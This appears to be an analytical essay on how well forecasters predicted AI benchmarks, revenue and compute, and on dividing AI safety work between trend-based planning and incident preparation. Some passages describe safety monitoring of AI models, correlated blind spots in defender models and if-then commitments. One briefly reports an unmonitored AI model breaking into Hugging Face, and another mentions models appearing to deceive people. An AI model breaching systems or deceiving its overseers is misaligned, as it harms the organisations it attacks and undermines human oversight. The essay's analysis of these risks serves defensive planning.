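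Real forecasts show the same problem. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 39 superforecasters 200 questions on many subjects. Some were about measured series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger would rise by at least 10%. Others came from betting and forecasting sites. The superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.118 on the series and 0.074 on the questions from the sites, where lower is better. This gap is weak evidence that events are easier to forecast, because a question about whether a series will pass a level near its present value is often close to a coin toss, and because the researchers scored forecasts on sites' unresolved questions against the site's crowd instead of the outcome. If the crowd's forecast is 30% and a forecaster agrees, she scores a perfect 0, although her expected score against the outcome is 0.21 if 30% is the right probability.

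ForecastBench now adjusts its scores for the difficulty of the questions, according to Epoch AI. This makes it fairer to compare forecasters who answered different questions. But the adjusted scores cannot show whether some kinds of question are easier to forecast than others, because the adjustment removes differences in difficulty. ForecastBench also has only yes-or-no questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out, so it cannot test forecasts of amounts.

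Numerical forecasts often get a log score instead, which compares how much probability the forecaster put near the true value with how much a flat forecast, spread evenly over the range the question allows, would put there. A score of 0 is no better than the flat forecast. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) mentions an earlier set of AI questions on which Metaculus forecasters averaged 1.77 for 11 numerical questions and 0.25 for 23 yes-or-no questions. This gap doesn't show that they were better at numerical questions, because even a perfect yes-or-no forecast puts only twice as much probability on the answer as a 50% forecast does, while a numerical forecast can put ten or a hundred times as much near the true value as a flat one.

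Prieto's analysis comes closest to comparing forecasts by kind of question. It covers 69 numerical questions about AI that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. Their average log score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, so AI quantities may be unusually hard to forecast. The analysis can't show whether AI events are even harder to forecast.

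To show this, a study would need a measure that works for both kinds of question. The skill score would work if it compared forecasts with a class average instead of with "no change". For an event, the class average is the base rate. For a quantity, it is the typical growth of similar series, such as the revenue of other young software companies. Errors for quantities would be measured on a logarithmic scale. Always answering no to the 20 events above would then correctly score just below 0.

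To test whether forecasts of trend-like questions are more accurate, researchers would rate each question as trend-like or event-like before anyone made a forecast, and the same people would answer both kinds over the same horizons. The study would have to be large, because if each event has a 5% chance, only about ten in 200 will happen. Questions that share a cause would also have to count together as little more than one, which would considerably reduce the effective number of questions in most sets about AI.

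### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, on subjects including AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and green energy. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. It did not beat the trend rule, though, and the evidence that it beat the no-change rule was weak.

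This is only modest support for extrapolation, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, for which "no change" means "no". Many others were about quantities that move slowly.

On AI, participants gave low probabilities to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
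| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A well-calibrated group would see four independent outcomes all land in the top fifth of its expectations about once in 600 tries. These four weren't independent, because better language models raised all of them. The participants had also finished forecasting just before ChatGPT came out. The results were closer to one large surprise than to four, but a large surprise on three benchmark scores still counts against the view that a measured series is safe to forecast.

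They did even worse on training budgets, which look more like a trend. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI expected 34% to 91%. Epoch AI now estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has been growing 3.5-fold a year. Over three years, 11% a year gives 1.4-fold growth, 91% gives sevenfold and the recent pace gives 43-fold. The participants were forecasting as far as 2050, which explains only some of their caution.

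Experts sometimes overestimate technology too, as they did on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount. Although the amount captured is a total, it would have failed the test of having many contributors, because a few plants account for most of it and one late project can ruin the forecast.

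Across all the tournament's questions, a trend line predicted outcomes as well as the participants did. On AI, people who predicted a departure from recent growth mostly got the direction wrong. These results don't go as far as suggesting that trends are easy to forecast.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the turn of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year ahead in AI, and 421 people answered. Most had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they weren't a typical crowd. Epoch AI analysed the results. Where OpenAI's o3 model had just set a record, the table uses that record as the starting value.

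| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking-contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | about 25% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
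| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating to high | Medium | 40% | Void |
| OpenAI raises its rating for model autonomy to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

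The benchmark forecasts were mostly close. Cybench was the main exception, partly because some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-bench, the respondents were off by 7 points, only slightly less than the 9-point error they would have made by assuming that o3's record would stand all year.

OpenAI's risk ratings are the event-like questions here, because each depends on one company's decision. The three forecasts that could be scored have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always forecasting 50%. The fourth question became void when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, a risk that questions about revenue growth don't carry. Respondents correctly expected models to struggle to invent new kinds of weapon, but they underrated another way a model could get OpenAI's high rating, which was by giving meaningful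 help to people with only basic training.

The two biggest misses were both forecasts of quantities. Revenue was 1.9 times its forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast. The revenue forecast was still much better than assuming no change, which would have put revenue at $4.7 billion, too low by a factor of 6.5. This gives the respondents' forecast a skill score of 0.88 on a logarithmic scale. Their forecast of public concern was much worse than assuming no change, which would have been off by a factor of about 1.5.

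The survey fits the distinction slightly, since its forecasts contained real information about growing series but little about one company's decisions. However, three scored events are far too few to support that conclusion, and one different decision by OpenAI would have changed their average completely.

### Why people missed revenue

About half of the 2025 error in forecasting annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) came from an out-of-date starting point. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at $6.4 billion. The respondents' median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the right starting point.

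The other half of the error came from underestimating growth. Combined revenue had tripled in 2024, and many respondents expected it to double or triple again, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Extending the 2024 pace from the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is closer than $16 billion but still far too low because growth sped up.

A range would have coped much better than a single number. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024) shows a median of $15.7 billion for the same question, with a middle half from $8.7 billion to $29.8 billion. The outcome was just above that. A result in the top quarter of a forecast should happen one time in four, so this was an ordinary surprise. (Only seven people had contributed, so it may also have been luck.)

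OpenAI and Anthropic had the best data on their own revenue, but they expected growth to slow earlier than it did. Epoch AI cites investor reports that OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic projected fourfold at most. Starting from $21 billion and $9 billion, their combined revenue would have reached about $82 billion by the end of the year. It reached $105 billion by August, according to You and Bye. Smooth exponential curves fit both companies' past revenue almost perfectly, but a good fit doesn't show when growth will slow, and there are sensible reasons to expect that it will.

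### The LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has made the same kind of error in several areas. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected a score of only 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, but a model almost immediately reached 33%, the panel's forecast for 2030. Todd, who reviewed the forecasts in October 2026, reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps on a different set of problems, since the benchmark's problems change. His own forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%.

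Todd also reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The forecasts of METR's time horizon show most clearly what went wrong. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast what the horizon would be at the end of the year, measured at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

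METR's published doubling times give a rough idea of what extrapolation would have produced. They are for the 50% horizon, but they can be applied to the same starting value:

| Source of the forecast | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2019 | 3.7 hours |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 10.9 hours |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
| Todd | 6 hours |

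The experts' forecast is close to the trend since 2019, and Todd's to the trend since 2023. They may not have calculated their forecasts from these trends, but the choice between a long record and a recent one mattered more than any other judgment they could have made. By September, GPT-6 Astra succeeded half the time on tasks about a working week long, so the leading models can almost certainly complete tasks longer than 3.5 hours 80% of the time.

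The panel and Todd forecast well when they expected little to happen. Like most forecasters, Todd thought AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. He was right, but someone who knew nothing about AI would have made the same forecast.

Todd's review probably makes forecasters look more timid than they were, because he wrote it in October. A rising quantity can pass a December forecast by July, but nobody can be sure it has fallen short until December is over. The review therefore includes forecasts that were too low but misses many that were too high. Todd's own median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and some of them were his own.

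### How much the experts disagree

LEAP asks its experts for ranges as well as medians, so the researchers can split the variation in the answers into two parts:

total variance = average variance of each expert's own forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

Across all the questions that allowed ranges, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within each expert's forecast and 51% from disagreement between experts. If the width of the range is proportional to the square root of the variance, picking out the one expert who is right would narrow the range by only about 30% (√0.49 = 0.7).

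The split differs somewhat by question:

| Forecast | Between experts | Within each expert |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 47% | 53% |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2027 and 2030 | 47% | 53% |
| Share of new-drug sales from drugs discovered by AI, 2027 and 2030 | 59% | 41% |
| Share of new-drug sales from drugs discovered by AI, 2040 | 52% | 48% |

Experts disagreed most about drug sales over the next few years, for which there was hardly any past data. That is what one would expect if a shared record brings people's estimates closer together. But the differences are small, and all of these questions are about shares. The panel's main event-like question, about a Millennium Prize problem, can't be split this way because each expert gave a single probability. The middle half of those probabilities ranged from 30% to 81%, so the experts disagreed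 widely.

A shared record can also lead people to make the same mistake. For work hours, the panel saw a starting value that the researchers later doubled, and everyone based their forecast on it. The error would not have shown up as disagreement or uncertainty.

### Metaculus and Our World in Data

Metaculus's *Forecasting Our World in Data* collected forecasts of 30 measures of progress, over horizons of one to 100 years, and published the results in February 2023. It is the best available side-by-side test of slow and fast series. The table shows the median forecasts for 2025 from Metaculus's professional forecasters. The outcomes come, in order, from Our World in Data, the Global Carbon Project, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the TOP500 list of supercomputers and Epoch AI.

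| Series | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Objects launched into space | 4,300 | 4,510 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions, billion tonnes | 38.1 | 38.1 (projected) |
| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles | 9,520 | about 9,610 |
| Fastest supercomputer, operations per second | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Largest AI training run, operations | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

Emissions and warheads change so little that a forecast of no change would also have done well. The professionals' forecast of space launches is more impressive because launches were growing fast. They expected 3,000 launches in 2023 and 4,300 in 2025, and the actual figures were about 2,900 and 4,510. So people can forecast a fast-growing series accurately, at least when one company accounts for much of it and that company's plans are widely known.

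The forecast for AI training compute was 17 times too low. The wider Metaculus crowd did better, but its median was still almost eight times too low. The professionals expected the fastest supercomputer to be more than twice as fast as it was. Prieto found the same overestimate and noted that scientists mostly use supercomputers for simulations, not AI. A forecaster who used supercomputers as a stand-in for AI compute would have been misled about both.

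Most of the error in the training compute forecast arose in the first year. The professionals expected the largest training run by the end of 2023 to use 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, but Google's Gemini Ultra used about 5 × 10²⁵ by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly eight times as many. Over the next two years they expected 4.5-fold growth, and actual growth was about tenfold, a much smaller error. The largest run, like the largest data center, is a record that depends on a single project. Metaculus made a fairly trend-like subject into a more event-like question by asking about this record instead of an average of several leading models.

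### Direction, agreement and accuracy

Forecasters in these exercises mostly underestimated AI's abilities and revenue. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, found this pattern in forecasts of benchmark scores he collected from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress most and still did so in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers had improved. The Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated.

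Forecasters can correct for an error that is consistently in one direction. Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone had multiplied the superforecasters' $90 billion forecast for OpenAI and Anthropic by 1.9, the size of the previous year's miss. The result, $171 billion, is much closer than $90 billion to the latest figures, which total about $151 billion. But raising every AI forecast would have made those about public concern, SWE-bench and supercomputers less accurate. Prieto found no overall bias when he pooled all his questions, because forecasts of benchmark scores were too low and forecasts of compute and paper counts were too high. A correction therefore has to be specific to one kind of quantity, and it will fail in the year when growth slows.

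Agreement is a poor sign of accuracy. The three groups' forecasts of METR's time horizon were within half an hour of each other, and AI had nearly reached the forecast levels before the survey closed. In LEAP's early surveys, superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers in 69% of comparisons, and the different kinds of expert hardly differed from one another. If forecasters all read the same charts and share the instinct that growth must slow, surveying more of them adds little. Averaging did help in the 2022 tournament, because it cancels errors that forecasters don't share.

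Accuracy on one kind of question also doesn't carry over to another. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including how much the United States spends on computer research and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave the Bostrom question a 1% chance of resolving yes, and experts gave it 9%. Researchers will then be able to compare the same people's accuracy on a trend and on an event, eight years after they made their forecasts.

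## How should AI safety work be divided between planning on trends and preparing for events?

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, even on quantities with long records, but people who work on AI safety still have to commit money and staff years ahead. They can use trends to decide how much to build and by when, and always keep part of their effort for events that could happen at any time. Putting all their effort into one kind of work makes sense only if they are fairly sure whether the trend will hold.

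### Work that can follow a trend

The capacity to test AI models is fairly easy to plan from trends. METR has to pay professionals to do longer tasks as models improve. Suppose an evaluator has three people each do 30 tasks of 40 hours at $100 an hour (invented figures), which comes to $360,000. A year later, the tasks will have to be 3.6 times as long if models follow METR's trend since 2019, and 17 times as long if they follow its trend since 2024. The budget should therefore rise to between $1.3 million and $6.2 million. That range is wide, but another $360,000 would be too little under either trend.

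Lawmakers rely on trends when they write compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. By 2025 the largest training run was about 50 times that size. A fixed threshold becomes outdated partly because the hardware needed to reach it gets about a third cheaper each year, so rules written for giant companies start to cover smaller ones. Algorithms also improve. If they keep halving the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, then after two years a developer can match a 10²⁵-operation model with an eighth of the compute and stay below the threshold. Both effects are foreseeable, so a law can include dates for reviewing the threshold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run will pass a threshold set at ten times today's largest in about 17 months.

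Companies can also time their research. If a company expects AI to have a dangerous ability in a certain number of years, it can work backwards to decide when to hire people to build the safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, recommends this in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

This gets much harder for long projects. Suppose researchers began a two-year project in September 2026 to develop a way to supervise AI agents, when the leading model could do tasks that take a person about a week. By the end of the project, METR's slower trend implies tasks of about three months, and its faster one almost six years. The researchers would do better to look for methods that work for tasks of any length, or to plan for usable results every few months.

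### Work that is useful whatever the date

Nobody could have predicted when an AI model would break into Hugging Face, but OpenAI could have prepared for a break-in somewhere. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a paper on incident response, explored contingency plans for dangerous models that pre-release checks fail to catch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now includes such a plan, covering detection, investigation, response and reporting to outsiders.

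In the detection step described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, so the compute needed to prepare for these unpredictable events follows a trend. If the monitored work grows 2.5-fold a year, the compute used for monitoring will grow about as fast.

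Securing model weights is useful against many threats. A thief who copies the weights can remove the model's safety training, and the company can't take the copy back. Karnofsky thinks strong security would probably also help against dangers nobody has thought of yet. However, Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND study that found the highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

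Governments need emergency powers and up-to-date contacts. The European Commission can already take a model off the market, but in an emergency officials would also need to know whom to call at the company and which hospitals or power companies depend on the model. They can find this out in advance without forecasting what the emergency will be.

The general case for such work rests on Juliette Kayyem's standard, which judges disaster management by the harm it avoids. According to Harvard Kennedy School, she argued on a conference panel in June 2026 that disasters are often unavoidable, and gave an example in which success depends on whether 100,000 people die or 4,000. Halving the damage from a disaster reduces the expected harm as much as halving its probability does. Progress in limiting damage is also easier to check, because officials can time a drill, while it is hard to tell whether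 a 2% risk has become a 1% risk.

Kayyem's standard works for disasters that leave people time to respond. It is less useful for human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI, because responders might get no chance to limit the damage. Safety work on those risks therefore has to focus mainly on prevention.

### Choosing between the two

Suppose a funder can pay for trend planning, event preparation or a mix of the two. The table shows an invented value for each option in three possible futures.

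| Plan | Trend holds | Progress accelerates sharply | A shock hits | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend planning | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Event preparation | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Mix | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

**Regret** is the difference between what a plan achieves and what the best plan would have achieved in the same future. If progress accelerates sharply, event preparation scores highest at 7 and trend planning scores 2, so trend planning has a regret of 5. The mix never has a regret above 2, so a funder who wants to limit the largest possible regret should choose it.

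A funder who can put probabilities on the futures should compare expected values instead. Let *p* be the chance that the trend holds, and split the rest equally between the other two futures:

trend planning = 10*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*)

event preparation = 4*p* + 6.5(1 − *p*)

mix = 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*)

Trend planning beats the mix when 2*p* is greater than 3.5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 64%. Event preparation beats the mix when *p* is below about 27%, and the mix is best between those two values.

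The right division depends heavily on how long the plan has to last. If a trend has a 10% chance of breaking each year, planning on the trend alone would be best for plans of up to four years, because the trend has a 66% chance of lasting that long. If the yearly chance of a break is 20%, the limit is two years.

The mix does well partly because its values are higher than the averages of the other two plans' values. This assumes that the first work of each kind is the most useful, which is probably true, since a first incident plan is more useful than its tenth revision. If the mix's values were exactly the averages, 7, 4.5 and 3.5, it would still have the smallest maximum regret, 3, but its expected value would never be higher than that of both other plans.

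Minimising regret is helpful when people can't agree on probabilities, as with a war over Taiwan, but it can be wasteful when they do agree. If the trend has a 95% chance of holding, choosing the mix gives up about 1.7 points of expected value to protect against the 5% chance that it doesn't.

### RAND's advice

Besides treating forecasts as scenarios and asking conditional questions, Sarma and colleagues want officials to set explicit triggers for reconsidering their plans. They recommend different triggers for different policies:

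- Security measures should respond when someone demonstrates a dangerous ability, because waiting until a product is on sale would be too late.
- Support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and restarting is costly.
- Help for workers can mostly wait for visible job losses, but governments have to build the systems for delivering it years earlier.

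Sarma and colleagues favour preparations that are useful in most futures, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. One reason is that premature rules can favour large companies, obstruct open-source developers and discourage research that nobody will ever know was lost. Another is that the common argument for preparing early, that preparing too much does less harm than preparing too little, could justify almost any amount of spending if taken to extremes.

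They want triggers to be concrete but warn against tripwires that set off a response automatically, and these two pieces of advice are in some tension. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated hard benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what each milestone meant. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger starts a review rather than a particular response.

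Officials can estimate when the review will be due. One of the RAND triggers is AI that can complete a several-week software project on its own. If the leading model could do one-week tasks in September 2026, METR's trends imply three-week tasks between about February and July 2027. A model that succeeds half the time on test tasks may not be able to run a real project, but officials could reasonably schedule the review for early 2027.

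In *Why shifting from prediction to foresight can help us plan*, the consultant Roger Spitz argues that governments and companies in general should imagine several futures instead of extrapolating, because extrapolation compounds flawed assumptions. But Sempere warns that scenario planning could be even worse than forecasting, because it may assume that planners already know roughly what is coming and may give them no way to notice when all their scenarios are wrong. Attaching probabilities and dates to the scenarios would help, since planners could then score them against what happens.

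### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment connects a trend to a prepared response. An AI company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. In Karnofsky's main example, the ability is to give a non-expert a substantial chance of making a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The company may then release the model only if determined users reliably fail to get that help from it, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it.

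People who disagree about when such an ability will arrive can still agree to the commitment, because it brings safeguards soon if the ability arrives soon and requires little beyond testing if the ability never arrives.

Safeguards take time to build, so the trigger has to come before the danger. If an ability doubles at regular intervals,

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(time needed to respond ÷ doubling time)

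Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous when they can do tasks that take a person a month, or 160 hours, and that a company needs nine months to build and test its safeguards. On METR's trend since 2019, the company should start work on them when its models can do tasks of about 62 hours. On the trend since 2024, it should start at about 20 hours, which the leading model had passed by September 2026. If the company had already built the safeguards and needed only three months to test them, it could wait until about 80 hours even on the faster trend.

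OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest case of such a trigger working. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. A model reaches that level in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Because OpenAI acted before it was certain, the commitment had the kind of safety margin that Karnofsky recommends.

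Other parts of the response took longer. By 18 August OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and released the model two days later with stronger protections. The whole process took 27 days. OpenAI judged both the model and the safeguards itself, and its leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, so outsiders can't easily tell whether 27 days was enough.

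### How if-then commitments fail

A trigger doesn't work if the measurement lags behind the model's ability. The model that broke into Hugging Face was not Astra, and OpenAI was not monitoring it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had reserved most of its monitoring for the work it considered riskiest. It has since extended monitoring to all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model, so the safeguard depends less on guessing each model's abilities correctly.

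Anthropic found that measurement can lag even when a company is looking for a particular danger. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards despite this uncertainty.

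A company can also change its commitment. Anthropic's original 2023 policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep the risks acceptable, but the version published in February 2026 dropped that promise. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, led the revision. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report two of the company's reasons: less careful companies might take the lead if Anthropic paused alone, and the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could force an expensive pause.

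Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They still prefer an honest policy to one Anthropic would not follow, and they note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. The old policy also had an escape clause, so the pause was never as firm as many people thought. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

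Clear thresholds are hard to write. For example, careful people could easily disagree about whether Anthropic has passed its new threshold for automated AI research, which is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. Progress before the speed-up was probably already faster than the 2018–2024 average, which suggests that Anthropic has passed the threshold. But AI caused only part of the speed-up, so Anthropic may not have passed it.

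*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* criticises if-then commitments more broadly, using the example of one that someone might have written in 2020. It would have called for a pause if AI ever appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. AI models have since done or nearly done both, and companies have not paused. The example relies on hindsight, because nobody made that commitment, and "appears to deceive" could cover anything from a harmless test result to a serious attack. But it shows how easily people can get used to behaviour they would once have treated as a warning.

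Independent testing and legal requirements would reduce these problems. An independent tester has less reason than the company to avoid declaring that a model has reached a threshold, and a law that covers every company removes much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep the risks low. A law would not make slow tests faster, so the safety margin would still have to allow for the delay.

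### When better forecasting is worth paying for

A forecast is useful to a decision-maker only if it could change the decision. The **value of information** is the expected value of the best choice with the information, minus the expected value of the best choice without it.

In the funder's example above, suppose the trend has a 50% chance of holding, with the other half split equally between acceleration and a shock. Without more information, the mix is best, with an expected value of 6.5. A study could tell the funder whether the trend will hold:

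| How often the study is right | Funder's choice if it predicts that the trend holds | Funder's choice if it predicts a break | Expected value | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Mix | Mix | 6.5 | 0 |
| 80% | Trend planning | Event preparation | 7.15 | 0.65 |
| 100% | Trend planning | Event preparation | 8.25 | 1.75 |

If the 80% study predicts that the trend will hold, the probability that it holds rises from 50% to 80%, and trend planning is worth 10 × 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 8.3. If the study predicts a break, event preparation is worth 4 × 0.2 + 6.5 × 0.8 = 6.0. The two predictions are equally likely, so the average value is 7.15.

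The 60% study is informative but worth nothing here, because the funder would choose the mix whatever the result. If each point is worth $10 million, the funder should pay at most $6.5 million for the 80% study. Learning whether a break would be an acceleration or a shock would add no value, because preparing for events is the best choice either way.

More forecasting research is worth doing if the answer would change what somebody does and research can reduce the error. The question of whether AI is speeding up research at OpenAI and Google as much as at Anthropic probably meets both conditions. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic changed some forecasts a lot, and similar studies could affect how soon governments act. The question of which company will lead in 2028 meets neither condition for a regulator whose rules apply to every large developer. The chance of a war over Taiwan matters to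 many decisions, but more forecasting would probably narrow the estimates only a little, so a buyer who depends on new chips may benefit more from finding a second supplier or stockpiling chips.

Many existing forecasting questions were not written to inform a decision. Sempere notes that one of the first questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI was how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030. He suggests asking instead whether particular safety research programmes will succeed, though he admits such questions may be harder to settle. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute similarly argued on the panel with Kayyem that researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about instead of the academic literature.

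Even a perfect study can't inform a decision if its results arrive afterward. Late results were part of Anthropic's trouble with its laboratory trial. A rougher test that takes a week could be more useful.

### Objections to dividing the work this way

Preparing for unspecified events can turn into a vague task that nobody finishes, so it needs a standard that people can pass or fail. For example, a company could require its staff to cut off a misbehaving model within 30 minutes in an unannounced drill. Once they pass reliably, further spending on preparation has to compete with other uses of the money. This works well for incident response but less well for broad aims such as "technical expertise", for which RAND gives no measure of how much would be enough.

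Critics can also object that a problem does not deserve more money just because it is easy to predict. They are right. A rough measure of what some safety work is worth is

value = chance of the harm × size of the harm × share of it the work would prevent

Suppose one harm is 90% likely and would cost $1 billion. A project that would prevent a tenth of it is worth $90 million. Another harm is only 2% likely but would cost $500 billion, so a project that would prevent a twentieth of it is worth $500 million. If the two projects cost the same, the second is the better choice, even though the harm it addresses probably won't happen. Predictability should mainly affect how people do the work, for example whether they can schedule it for a particular year.

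Short timelines are harder to plan for. If AI replaces human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, there may be little time to notice a change and adapt. Sarma and colleagues accept that under the shortest timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready. Suppose this lowers the mix's value under sharp acceleration in the choice table from 6 to 3. The mix still has the smallest maximum regret, now 4, but it has the highest expected value only if the chance that the trend holds is between about 43% and 50%, instead of between 27% and 64%. Someone who expects sharp acceleration should therefore put more into event preparation now, starting with measures that take only weeks, such as setting up monitoring and emergency contacts.

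Plans based on trends also tend to fail together. If an evaluation budget, a compute threshold and a research timetable all assume the same growth rate, a break in that trend can ruin all three. Planners can spot this shared risk by writing down the rate each plan assumes. They can then test each plan against a faster and a slower rate, and fund some work that doesn't depend on the rate.

Preparations for events can also fail together. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending models have the same blind spots as the models they watch, adding more defenders will help much less than it seems. Simple barriers that don't depend on a model's judgment, such as no internet connection, would still work when the defending models fail.
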